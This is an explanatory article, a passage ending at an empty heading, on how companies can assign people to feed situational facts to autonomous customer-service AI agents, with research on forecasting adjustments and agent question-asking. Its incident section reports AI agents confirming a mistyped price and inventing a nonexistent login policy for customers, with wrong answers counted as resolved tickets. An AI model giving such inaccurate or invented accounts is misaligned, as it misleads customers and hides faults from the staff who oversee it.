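# Assigning people to supply context to autonomous customer-facing agents

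## What is contextual oversight of a customer-facing agent?

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that talks with customers and can take actions for them, such as issuing a refund, without a person approving each step. Contextual oversight means giving the agent facts it cannot get from its data and tools, and changing or stopping its actions based on those facts.

In a hypothetical case, a telecom company's broadband fails across one district one evening. The company's autonomous agent walks each caller through restarting the router and, when that doesn't work, books a technician for later in the week. The network engineers know that a digger has cut a fibre cable and that no router in the district will connect before midnight, but nobody has yet entered the fault in the status system that the agent checks. The agent therefore follows its instructions correctly but gives every caller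 useless advice and an unnecessary appointment.

The engineers have situational information, meaning facts about the present case or moment that affect which action is right but that the agent's data and tools do not show. The telecom company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, as distinct from the firms that built the model or the software. An overseer is the person the deployer assigns to carry out contextual oversight of a workflow, meaning the steps from a customer's request to its close. On the evening of the outage, either the company had no overseer or the engineers had not told the overseer what they knew.

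### How the agent works, and what a person can change

This description follows the list of parts in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that want to deploy agents. An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model has general ability but no continuously updated knowledge of the company. So each time a customer speaks or writes, the software around the model assembles one long text for it: the company's instructions, the conversation so far, seemingly relevant passages from the knowledge base, and any stored notes about the customer. The model responds with either a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a connection to another system, such as the one that books technicians. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it,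 adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply.

IMDA names several controls on this loop: access controls, which limit what the agent may see or change; guardrails, which automatically check its behaviour; and human approvals. Logs record what happened. Most agents also have an escalation rule, which sets when a conversation should go to a person.

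The cut cable can therefore affect what callers hear only if somebody gets that fact into the text the model works from or changes what the surrounding software allows.

| Part | In the telecom case | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General language ability, nothing about tonight | The deployer can switch to another model, which would know no more about the cable |
| Instructions | "For a lost connection, begin with a router restart" | The wording, including a temporary line about the district |
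| Knowledge base | Articles on faults, prices and refund terms | Any article: add, correct or withdraw it |
| Tools | Line-status lookup, technician booking, refund payment | Which tools the agent has, whether it can write or only read, and up to what amount |
| Memory | Notes on the customer's earlier calls | Wrong or stale notes |
| Escalation rule | Pass the call to staff after two failed restarts | The threshold, or a new rule for callers from the district |

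IMDA counts outside knowledge sources as part of memory. The table lists them separately because a company's articles apply to everyone and its notes on a customer apply to one person, so correcting an article is different work from correcting a note. The right-hand column describes what is possible in principle, and a particular supervisor may not have the access to do any of it at a given moment.

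A supervisor can restrict an agent without giving it the information it lacks. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to do them. Switching off the booking tool narrows the action-space and stops the pointless appointments, but callers still spend ten minutes restarting routers. Replacing "use your judgement" with a fixed procedure narrows the autonomy and leaves the same problem. Adding a sentence about the cable to the instructions would probably prevent both the appointments and the restarts. IMDA observes that most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy, so an overseer will often need to know which of the two produced a behaviour before trying to change it. For example, if a hard-coded rule books the technician, a new sentence in the instructions won't stop the bookings.

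### Levels of human involvement

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, citing a scheme from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Suppose a customer asks for a $60 refund after a week without service.

- *Agent proposes, human operates.* A person reviews and approves every action. The agent prepares the $60 refund, and nothing happens until a clerk approves it.
- *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it, ask for a change or take over at any time. Here the agent talks to the customer and looks up the account unaided, then waits before paying the $60. A supervisor who sees the conversation going wrong can step in sooner.
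- *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures. IMDA's own example is a payment above a set amount. If the company sets the amount at $200, the agent pays the $60 by itself and would wait over a refund of $250.
- *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval. It pays the $60, and an auditor may look at the payment next week.

A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where the agent must wait for a person's approval. IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. These criteria are sensible for refunds, but the router advice meets none of them. It moves no money, the customer can undo it, and the agent gives it routinely. A company running its agent under "agent operates, human approves" could give the wrong advice to a whole district without any of the calls reaching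 a checkpoint.

Moving up to "agent proposes, human operates" does not fix this by itself either. A clerk who has not heard about the cable would read "please restart your router", find nothing wrong with it, and approve it several hundred times. The four levels grade how often a person must consent, but not what that person knows, and handling the outage correctly depends on that knowledge. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so a busy contact centre could not realistically have a person approve everything.

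A more relevant way to classify these arrangements is by who owns each activity and what triggers its handover. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) does this for six modes of work in technical support, ranging from AI that only makes suggestions to human staff to full automation. It considers three possible triggers: a step fixed in advance by the workflow, the agent's own uncertainty, and a supervisor's decision to step in.

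Of those triggers, only a supervisor's decision to step in is likely to help during the outage. The company's workflow has no step for asking the engineers whether the network is up. The agent is also unlikely to be uncertain enough to ask for help, since a failed router restart is routine and the agent in one conversation does not normally see the two hundred others like it. Wulf and colleagues use the term "human-on-the-loop" for an arrangement in which a supervisor, on hearing about the cable, acts without waiting for a request. It is the closest of their six modes to contextual oversight.

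They based their taxonomy only on public material, such as product pages, documentation and promotional videos, about three platforms (from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow), which they collected in April and May 2025. The taxonomy describes well what vendors had designed or advertised by then. But they did not observe support teams at work, so it is not evidence that supervisors with the power to step in do so in time.

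An escalation passes a question or a conversation from the agent to a person. The agent, monitoring software or the person can start it. A takeover is an escalation after which the person finishes the conversation. For example, the agent might ask a supervisor "is there a fault in this district?", get an answer and carry on with the call, which is an escalation without a takeover. It becomes a takeover if the supervisor steps in to handle the rest of a call, perhaps because the customer's medical alarm depends on the line. A company needs both kinds of escalation, but takeovers alone would be a poor response to the cut cable because there are too many callers and they all need the same information.

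### Neighbouring kinds of work

Companies that deploy agents usually have people who review transcripts and people who keep the software running, but together these two groups mostly do not cover contextual oversight.

A reviewer who checks outputs for errors, such as a wrong price or an invented refund term, compares the agent's replies with some standard, typically the knowledge base and the company's policies. The router advice passes such a review because it matches the article on lost connections word for word. It was wrong only on that evening and in that district, and the reviewer's standard has no information about either. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong, and suggests watching how often reviewers override the agent, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. That measure is useful, but it can mislead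 here because an attentive reviewer who lacks the relevant fact will also have a low override rate.

Technical maintenance deals with faults in the agent itself, such as a broken tool connection, a new model version that behaves differently from the old one, or slow replies. On the evening of the outage, the agent has no such fault, and an engineer looking at its dashboard would see normal response times, working tools, and nothing to repair.

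A more closely related practice is what the software trade calls context engineering. Rob Mansfield, technology chief of the contact-centre vendor Content Guru, describes it in Call Centre Helper's *Why the Best Contact Centres Will Combine Agentic AI With Human Judgement* as providing the right information for the AI to do its job. According to the article, an agent may need to know, among other things, what the company has already told the customer, which policy applies and whether the customer is vulnerable. Much of that can come from a well-built connection to the customer's record, and where it can, the deployer should build the connection rather than pay someone to enter the information. Contextual oversight covers the remaining facts, which have not reached any system yet or are in one that nobody thought to connect. Some of these facts may later reach the agent automatically. For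 example, if the company links the engineers' fault log to the agent, a person no longer has to tell it about a cut cable once an engineer has logged the fault.

### Doing a task and answering for it

The agent handled calls during the outage, but it cannot meaningfully answer to customers or regulators for the results, so a person must. The workflow owner is the named person who answers for the results of a workflow that an agent carries out. IMDA holds that the organisations deploying agents and the people overseeing them remain accountable for what the agents do, and it also suggests how to divide duties among teams. Call Centre Helper likewise says that the business is still responsible for the outcome when an AI tool makes a mistake.

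Wulf and colleagues treat ownership and task delegation as separate questions. In one of their modes, the AI gathers the data and writes the whole solution, but authority stays with the human who must approve it. In another, a person carries out a single fixed step in a process that the AI otherwise runs, without necessarily being responsible for the whole process.

The overseer's job is also different from the workflow owner's. Suppose the manager of the telecom company's repairs department owns the workflow for broadband faults. She is accountable for the wasted appointments, even though she was at home when they happened. The overseer is whoever was on shift and responsible for finding out about the cable and telling the agent. In a small firm, one person may do both jobs. But a company can name an owner for every workflow and still have nobody responsible for updating the agent at 7.40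 in the evening.

Contact centres did this work long before they had autonomous agents, and usually split it among several roles. A shift supervisor who heard of an outage would tell staff to stop troubleshooting routers. A knowledge manager updated the articles staff read from and withdrew any that had become wrong. A duty manager, in charge outside office hours, could decide to give everyone in the district a credit. Staff also learned a good deal informally, from a colleague at the next desk or from taking the fifth identical call in a row. An autonomous agent gets this information only if somebody arranges to supply it.

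### How widely companies use such agents

It is hard to tell how much of this work has moved to agents because official surveys count all kinds of chatbots together. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses had used AI in the previous twelve months and that 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chatbots, up from 24.8% a year earlier. That is about 5% of all businesses, including those whose bots only answer questions. A survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner suggests a share roughly half as large. Western Standard reported that 16% of businesses in the survey used AI in 2025 and that 15% of these used it for customer service applications such as chatbots, which is a little over 2% of the total.

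American figures are less specific. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Customer service was not among the three most common functions, which were sales and marketing, strategy and business development, and IT. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey report from the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. But those respondents most often named IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so the growth may have little to do with customers.

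Counting firms understates the use of these agents in one respect, because a single large company can hold a very large number of conversations. Airbnb is the clearest example. In its *Earnings Call Transcript* for the third quarter of 2025, the company described a support assistant that could cancel or change a reservation within the chat, and said the assistant had cut the need for human agents by 15%. A year later, about 40% of all support issues were ending without a human agent, up from a third one quarter earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026). Support cost per booking fell by more than 17%. The 40% figure counts issues that the company regards as resolved, but it does not show how many involved an action such as a cancellation, or whether the guests agreed that the matter was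 closed.

Airbnb may not be typical. IT-Online's *Customers prefer third-party GenAI to chatbots* (2026) reported on a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, conducted in February and March 2026, that found no statistically significant change in the use of company chatbots since 2022. Customers were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool as to the company's own bot. Gartner analyst Eric Keller said part of the reason was that many company chatbots are still designed mainly to answer questions, while customers increasingly want a tool that will book the appointment or update the account.

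## What do people in the organisation know that the agent cannot see?

Staff know a great deal that never reaches a customer-facing agent, for various reasons. A company can fix some of these gaps once with software, but others recur, so someone has to keep supplying the missing information.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use human judgment to separate cases that "look the same" to a predictive algorithm. The same idea works as a test in customer service. An agent lacks situational information if its data is the same for two cases that a well-informed colleague would treat differently. Suppose two callers report dead broadband, one from the district with the cut cable and one from across the city. The agent gets the same complaint and the same failed connection from both, but a network engineer would tell the first to wait until midnight and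 the second to restart the router.

### Six reasons why the agent lacks a fact

The six kinds of missing information below run roughly from those that better data connections would remove to those that they would leave untouched.

Another department may hold the fact that the agent needs. A customer asks where her refund is, and her service record shows that an employee promised it on Monday. The payments system shows that the bank sent the money back because her card had expired. An agent that can read only the service record will tell her that the refund is on its way. *More customer context does not guarantee faster resolution*, an August 2026 blog post by the consultancy Okoone, discusses refunds like this and cites a survey of 1,000 human contact-centre workers by Verint, which sells contact-centre software. The workers said that they had to search for information on 45% of calls and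 that each search took about three minutes. These are staff estimates published by a vendor, so they are rough, but they suggest that the problem is common.

Connecting the agent to the payments system would remove the refund gap, provided the connection carries more than the status. INFORMS's *Context is Key* (2026), an article from the professional society for operations research, points out that staff interpret company data using background knowledge that an agent lacks. They know that a stock count refreshes only every four hours, or that the same customer number means different people in billing and in sales. To reach the same conclusions, the agent needs a timestamp on the stock count and an explicit mapping between the customer numbers. Engineers can set up both once, so nobody has to repeat the work for each conversation.

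Sometimes nobody has recorded the fact yet, as with the cut cable. A link to the engineers' fault log helps only once somebody makes an entry, though automatic line monitoring could shorten that wait. Other new facts have no sensor to detect them. For example, a depot manager decides at 4 p.m. to send the delivery vans home because of ice, but the tracking system shows the parcels as "out for delivery" until the drivers scan them back in the next morning.

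Some of what the agent cannot see happens outside the firm. For example, after a river floods a town, an energy supplier's agent may go on quoting late-payment fees to people who have had to leave their homes. The agent could learn about the flood from a feed of official warnings, which a large supplier should probably buy. But no feed contains the supplier's own response, such as which postcodes get a break from fees and for how long. Somebody in the company has to decide that and pass it on to the agent.

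Much of what experienced staff know is unwritten. MindStudio's *What Is Contextual Stewardship?*, a blog post from a vendor of agent-building software, gives the example of a company that requires two approvals for supplier payments above $10,000 because of a fraud five years earlier. An agent can follow that rule without knowing the reason for it, but it cannot then recognise a request that satisfies the rule and defeats its purpose. For example, a phone company might refuse to send a replacement SIM card on the day a customer changes address, because thieves used the two requests together. A thief could get around that rule by changing the address at 11.50 p.m. and asking for the card at 12.05 a.m.

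Customer history is often unwritten too. In another MindStudio example, an agent ranks a client's mildly worded complaints as low priority, while a member of staff knows that the client is deciding whether to renew. Writing such knowledge down helps, and one sentence in the knowledge base would explain the SIM card rule. But people rarely recall everything they know until a case reminds them of it, and a relationship with a customer can change in a week. MindStudio's post is marketing and has no data on how often such cases arise, though the examples are believable.

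A record can also be wrong. An email to 40,000 customers gives the new monthly price as £12 when it should be £21, and the marketing team notices ten minutes later. The agent still has the email among its documents and confirms £12 to everyone who asks. A better connection to the company's records would not correct the price. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the email with the billing system, if the billing system has the right price and somebody has set up the comparison. Even then, a person must decide whether the company will honour the £12.

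Finally, the company may be keeping the fact from the agent because it is confidential. For example, a bank's fraud team may be watching an account and not want the holder to find out. Connecting the team's case file to the agent would be easy, but the agent might reveal anything in the text it works from. In a small comparison in *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle private information in group conversations, human role-players committed no privacy violations across five scenarios, while the best language model had a violation score of 0.02. That score is low, but a bank with a million conversations a month could not accept it for a fraud inquiry. Instead of sharing the file, the team can give the agent an instruction without the reason, such as "pass questions about payments on this account to the security desk".

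An agent can also have a fact and fail to use it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) distinguishes this from lacking the fact, and the remedy is different. If the outage notice is in the knowledge base but the search does not retrieve it, the company needs to repair the search rather than have someone retype the notice into the instructions every evening.

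### How much a missing fact is worth

No overseer can pass on everything, so it helps to know which facts are worth the trouble. Decision theory has a standard measure, the value of information, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and by Howard in 1966. For a fact that the agent could learn with certainty before acting, it is:

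E[max U(a, z)] − max E[U(a, z)]

Here *a* is the action, such as troubleshooting the router, and *z* is the true state of the world, such as whether there is an outage. The utility, U(a, z), measures how good the result is when the agent takes that action in that state. E is the expected value, an average over the possible states weighted by their probabilities, and max means picking the best action.

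Both terms involve averaging over the states and choosing the best action, but in a different order. In the second term, the agent must choose without knowing the fact, so it picks the action with the best average result across the states. In the first term, the agent learns the state before choosing, so the term averages the results of the best action for each state. The difference is what the agent gains by learning the fact before it chooses. It can never be negative, because an informed agent could always make the same choice it would have made without the fact.

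In the telecom case, suppose a caller whose broadband is down has a 0.1 probability of being in an unrecorded outage. The utilities below are invented for illustration.

| Action | No outage (probability 0.9) | Outage (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshoot the router | 5 | −10 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5 |
| Announce an outage | −8 | 4 | 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 4 = −6.8 |

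Without the fact, the agent does best by troubleshooting every time, which has an expected value of 3.5. With the fact, it troubleshoots when there is no outage and announces the outage when there is one, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. The fact is therefore worth 4.9 − 3.5 = 1.4 per conversation.

All of that 1.4 comes from evenings with an outage. When there is no outage, the agent would have troubleshot anyway, so the overseer's information adds nothing. One conversation in ten takes place during an outage, and there the information raises the result from −10 to 4, a gain of 14. A manager who samples calls from evenings without an outage would reasonably conclude that the overseer contributes nothing.

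A fact is valuable to the agent only if it can change what the agent does. With these utilities, announcing an outage becomes the better choice once the probability of an outage passes about 0.48. If a rumour raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent will keep troubleshooting, so passing on the rumour achieves nothing until somebody checks it.

The value of a supervisor's reports also depends on their reliability. If the supervisor misses one outage in ten and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when the network is fine, following the reports yields an expected 4.175. The reports are therefore worth 0.675 per conversation, a little under half the value of perfect knowledge. Most of the loss comes from false alarms, because ordinary evenings are nine times as common as outages.

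Dong and colleagues subtract the effort of answering a question from the value of the answer, so asking is worthwhile only if the value is greater. If interrupting an engineer takes 2 units of effort and the answer is worth 1.4 units to a call, asking for that call alone loses 0.6. But if the same answer serves two hundred callers, the effort per call is 0.01. When many conversations need the same fact, having somebody tell the agent once takes much less effort than having the agent ask in each conversation.

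The worth of a fact also depends on which other facts the agent already has. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured this in a benchmark of planning tasks called Ask2Decide. They use a related quantity that needs no probabilities, called regret, which is the loss that can still result from the safest plan when the planner does not know whether a fact holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. One task involves planning rides for two vehicles. The records give 11:40 as the time by which the first vehicle must be back, but the actual deadline is 10:00. The regret for this fact is 0.353 for a planner with only the records and 0.007 for one who knows all the other hidden facts. For an unrecorded 25-minute limit on rides, regret rises from 0 with only the records to 0.141 with all the other hidden facts.

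Tang and colleagues also show that a fact can reduce profit without changing the best decision. In a task about blending ingredients for sweets, a higher price for glucose syrup cuts the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged. Similarly, the repair bill for the cut cable may matter a great deal to the telecom company, but it doesn't change what the agent should tell a caller.

### Whether people's extra knowledge helps in practice

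These calculations assume that people use their knowledge well. The American psychologist Paul Meehl spent much of his career showing that simple formulas often predict better than experts, but in the 1950s he also gave the classic example of when a person should overrule one. A formula predicts, from a professor's habits and characteristics, that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Anybody sensible would drop that prediction on learning that the professor had just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it.

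The cut cable is a broken leg in this sense because it is rare, decisive and easy to confirm. But people also see exceptions where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

Sales forecasting provides the largest body of evidence on this question. In many companies, software produces a forecast for each product, which a planner may then change, supposedly to allow for something the software has no data on, such as next month's promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. On average, the planners' changes improved accuracy in three of the companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy.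 Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the four companies, reports that they changed 75% of their forecasts on average, and that a food manufacturer changed 91%. Excluding the one retailer, the changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. If those companies had made only the downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

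Fildes and Goodwin think that large changes do better because making one takes nerve, so a planner usually has a solid reason for it. Planners often make small changes to show that they have looked at the forecast. This is an inference from interviews and from watching review meetings, but it fits the broken-leg idea well, since planners added value when they knew something specific but not when they tinkered, which made the forecasts worse.

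The retailer's planners doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%, when they made upward changes. They were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is higher than expected sales. This mixed what they knew about demand with a view about how much stock to hold, and nobody could separate the two afterwards.

More recent evidence is less favourable to the planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

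This is a serious warning against expecting staff to improve an agent's decisions just because they can change them, but it probably overstates the problem for contextual oversight. A planner has to guess how much a promotion will raise sales in four weeks' time, whereas an overseer who reports a cut cable is describing something that has already happened and that an engineer can confirm. The results apply more directly to an overseer's predictions, such as how many customers will complain about a price rise.

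### Why people misuse what they know

Two sets of experiments help explain the poor results. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products and showed them an algorithm's predictions. Participants sometimes had private information that the algorithm did not use. They tended to follow what the researchers call naïve advice-weighting, which means they took a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they had private information.

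Always splitting the difference between a software forecast and a planner's estimate gives too little weight to her knowledge and too much to her hunches. Suppose a contact centre's software predicts 1,000 calls for Monday. The planner knows that a letter about a price rise arrives that morning and correctly expects 1,200. If she splits the difference, she forecasts 1,100 and makes only half the correction needed. The following Monday, the software predicts 1,000 again. She knows nothing special but has a feeling that it will be quiet, so she guesses 900. Splitting the difference gives 950, when she should have kept the 1,000.

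In the first experiment, this bias raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers showed people which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and error fell by 25%. In the third, they steered people away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, and error fell by 34%. The same help could benefit an overseer. An overseer who can see that the agent has the line status and the customer's contract, but not the engineers' chat channel, has a much better idea of what to add.

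*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem mathematically. In its model, a decision-maker has private information, receives a recommendation from an AI system and may combine the two imperfectly. One possible mistake is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping evidence as independent. For instance, a supervisor reads in a file that a customer has missed two payments, and the agent recommends refusing him credit because of those payments. If she treats the recommendation as a second reason for refusal, she counts the payments twice.

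*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares two ways to ask people for input to a prediction algorithm. A company can ask a person for a direct forecast, or for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only the person has. The paper's mathematical models show that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and its experiments with students and online workers support this.

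In a simplified model, the true number of calls is P + V, where P is the part that follows from public data and V is the effect of the private fact. A person who gives a direct forecast estimates both parts with some error, so the answer is P + V + e₁ + e₂. A person who gives only the adjustment reports V + e₂. The algorithm already estimates P well, so the direct forecast adds the error e₁ but no useful information. In the price-letter example, the planner might know that the letter will bring 200 extra calls and still forecast 1,130, because she misremembers a normal Monday as 930.

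Ibrahim and colleagues found that the advantage grows with people's random error in handling the public data and shrinks with their random error in handling the private information. It disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster, though few supervisors are that consistent at the end of a late shift.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Unlike a forecasting program, a language-model agent can ask questions, and Ask2Decide tests whether it can find out what it needs that way. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing, and gave the agent a request and an incomplete set of records. An operator, either a person or a simulated one, holds the missing facts. As in customer service, some of these facts were never written down, some changed after the records were made, and some were recorded incorrectly. The agent can question the operator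 before it submits a plan, and a solver then checks the plan against the true facts.

Four leading models could mostly solve the problems when they received all the facts at the start, but they did not find out enough when they had to ask. When they had to ask, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they were given the facts. Even for the best model, the average loss on the first plan rose from 0.03 to 0.60, where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 an impossible one.

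The models were also poor at telling useful facts from useless ones. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding "twins" that do not. In the ride-planning task, for example, the plan changes if the first vehicle returns early but not if the second does. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so their questions were only slightly better than chance at targeting the useful facts.

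Asking for information is harder in the benchmark than it would be in most companies, because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. A general question like "any other constraints?" produces no information, whereas a real engineer would mention the cut cable without being asked. The same models did far better when someone gave them the facts, which is a good argument for an overseer who volunteers information.

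*SOTOPIA-TOM* also found that people were better than models at seeking out information that others hold. Human role-players scored 0.78 on its measure of this, while the best model, GPT-5 with added coaching, scored 0.32. With only five scenarios and three people in each, the size of the gap is uncertain, and newer models may have narrowed it.

Dong and colleagues tried to improve agents' questions by having the model itself calculate the value of information. The model lists candidate questions, estimates how likely each answer is and how much it would improve the model's choice, then asks the best question if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

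The method is promising for questions about what the customer wants, but it would probably not have helped with the outage. The model supplies the probabilities, and if it estimates the chance of an unrecorded outage at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the calculated value of asking falls from 1.4 to 0.014. The agent would then carry on troubleshooting. The questions in those tests also go to the user, and a caller whose broadband is down does not know that a digger has cut a cable.

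### Asking for the fact

All this suggests that a company should ask its overseers for the missing fact rather than a rival decision. "What do you know about tonight's calls from this district that the status system doesn't show?" is a better question than "How should the agent handle these calls?" The second question invites the supervisor to redo the whole job, including the parts the agent does well, and to mix her knowledge with her habits. She might tell the agent to book a technician for everybody, to be safe. If she instead says that a cut cable means no router in the district will connect before midnight, the agent can tell one caller to wait and offer a call from staff to another, who has a medical alarm on the line. Unlike an instruction to give every caller a £10 credit, this is a fact that a colleague can check, and it is obvious when it stops being true.

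There are exceptions. The fraud team cannot share what it knows, so it has to give the agent an instruction instead. Someone with the authority to decide whether to honour the mistaken £12 price must make that decision and tell the agent the result. In such cases the overseer should at least keep a private record of the reason. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies they studied closely did so effectively. Those four had little to learn from when a change went wrong.

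The question also needs to be specific, because people forget to mention things even when they can see that something is wrong. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 human operators. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the operators' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A supervisor who tells the agent only that "the advice for these callers is wrong" also leaves out the fact it needs. She is more likely to mention the cable if she is asked which district and service are affected, and until what time.

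## What goes wrong when nobody is assigned to supply that knowledge?

Asking for a missing fact only works if somebody in the company has the job of answering. In five public incidents between 2022 and 2026, an automated system gave customers a wrong, odd or offensive message that people in the company could have corrected. Public reports do not show whether any of the five companies had assigned a particular person to keep the system informed, so the incidents are good evidence of how facts fail to reach an agent but weaker evidence that an unfilled role was the cause.

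### A price email with the wrong number of rolls

Who Gives A Crap is an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription. In mid-2026 its co-founder Simon Griffiths emailed subscribers that prices would rise by "a few dollars". One customer's email said that a subscription would change from 48 rolls for $66 to 24 rolls for $69.50, but the 24 was a typo for 48. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the typo made the price per roll seem to rise from $1.38 to $2.90. The real new price was about $1.45 a roll, a 5% increase.

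The customer wrote back to question the increase. An AI agent, replying as the company's "Customer Happiness Team", apologised for unclear messaging and confirmed that the subscription would go from 48 rolls to 24. The news site SmartCompany first reported the incident, according to *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026). A company spokesperson then confirmed the typo and said the company had "immediately shut down" the agent, sent the customer a correction, and found and fixed the root cause. The published statements do not identify the root cause.

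The agent's reply repeated the email's figures exactly, so it was probably working from the email. Nobody outside the company knows whether it could also look up the subscription in the billing system. Either it could and failed to use the right price, or its only evidence was an email with a mistake in it. Comparing the email with Griffiths's general announcement would not have helped much, because $69.50 is a few dollars more than $66. The error was in the number of rolls, and spotting it takes some knowledge of the business, because a company would be unlikely to halve a delivery and describe the change as a few dollars.

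Whoever set the new prices knew the right answer. But probably nobody had noticed the typo before the customer wrote in, so an overseer probably could not have warned the agent about it. An overseer could still have prepared the agent for the price rise, because a company about to email its subscribers about prices can expect questions. The overseer could have given the agent the new price list on the morning of the mailing, or told it to pass every question about the increase to staff for a week.

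The company did have people in charge of customer support. The May 2026 notes to Chattermill's *How To Love A Customer Podcast* feature the company's director of customer experience operations. One part of the department answers customers, while another looks for patterns in the conversations. According to the notes, the company had also put an AI-assisted process in its email queue, but they do not say who, if anyone, had to tell the agent about a price change.

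*Case study Who Gives a Crap*, published by KODIF, which supplies the company with agents for email and chat, describes how such a queue can work. When KODIF's agent answers an emailed question, it marks the ticket as solved. If something in the message seems to need a person, the ticket stays open for staff. The news reports do not name the tool that confirmed the wrong price, so it may not have been KODIF's. But if it worked the same way, it would have marked the ticket as solved after giving the wrong answer, and staff would have had no reason to look at it.

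The same case study shows how a mistake like this can look like a success. KODIF says that it resolved 63% of 1,554 email tickets end to end in the first quarter of 2026. Its more detailed figures list 980 emails (63%) as "contained" and 488 (31%) as "fully resolved". In customer service, a contained conversation is usually one that ended without a human agent joining it, so a customer who accepted the false price and left would count as contained.

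### A login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, users of the coding assistant Cursor found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. When some of them emailed customer support, "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that there was no new policy and that Sam was a bot. Users spread the story on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell then apologised on Reddit for an incorrect response from a "front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

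Cursor's staff knew, or could quickly have found out, that nobody had introduced a new login policy. That fact was hard to supply in advance because no overseer can list every policy a company doesn't have. It would have been more useful to tell the bot that some users were being logged out for a reason nobody yet understood. After the first complaints, a short note would have been enough: "Some users are losing their login when they change device. We are investigating, so do not offer an explanation." The bot could then have answered truthfully, though it might still have occasionally invented a cause.

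It isn't clear whether anyone at Cursor knew about the fault when the bot sent its first replies. Truell's statement shows only that the company was investigating by the time he posted. The engineers may have learned of the problem from the public discussion, because the customers who could have told them had written to the bot. A bot that describes a fault as intended behaviour also discourages people from reporting it again, which may have delayed the repair.

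Another Cursor customer told Goldman about a different problem, an error that would not clear. Support sent her the same canned and probably AI-written reply several times before she gave up on the feature. This is only one customer's account, but it suggests that repeated complaints did not reliably reach a person.

### A ticket that did not exist

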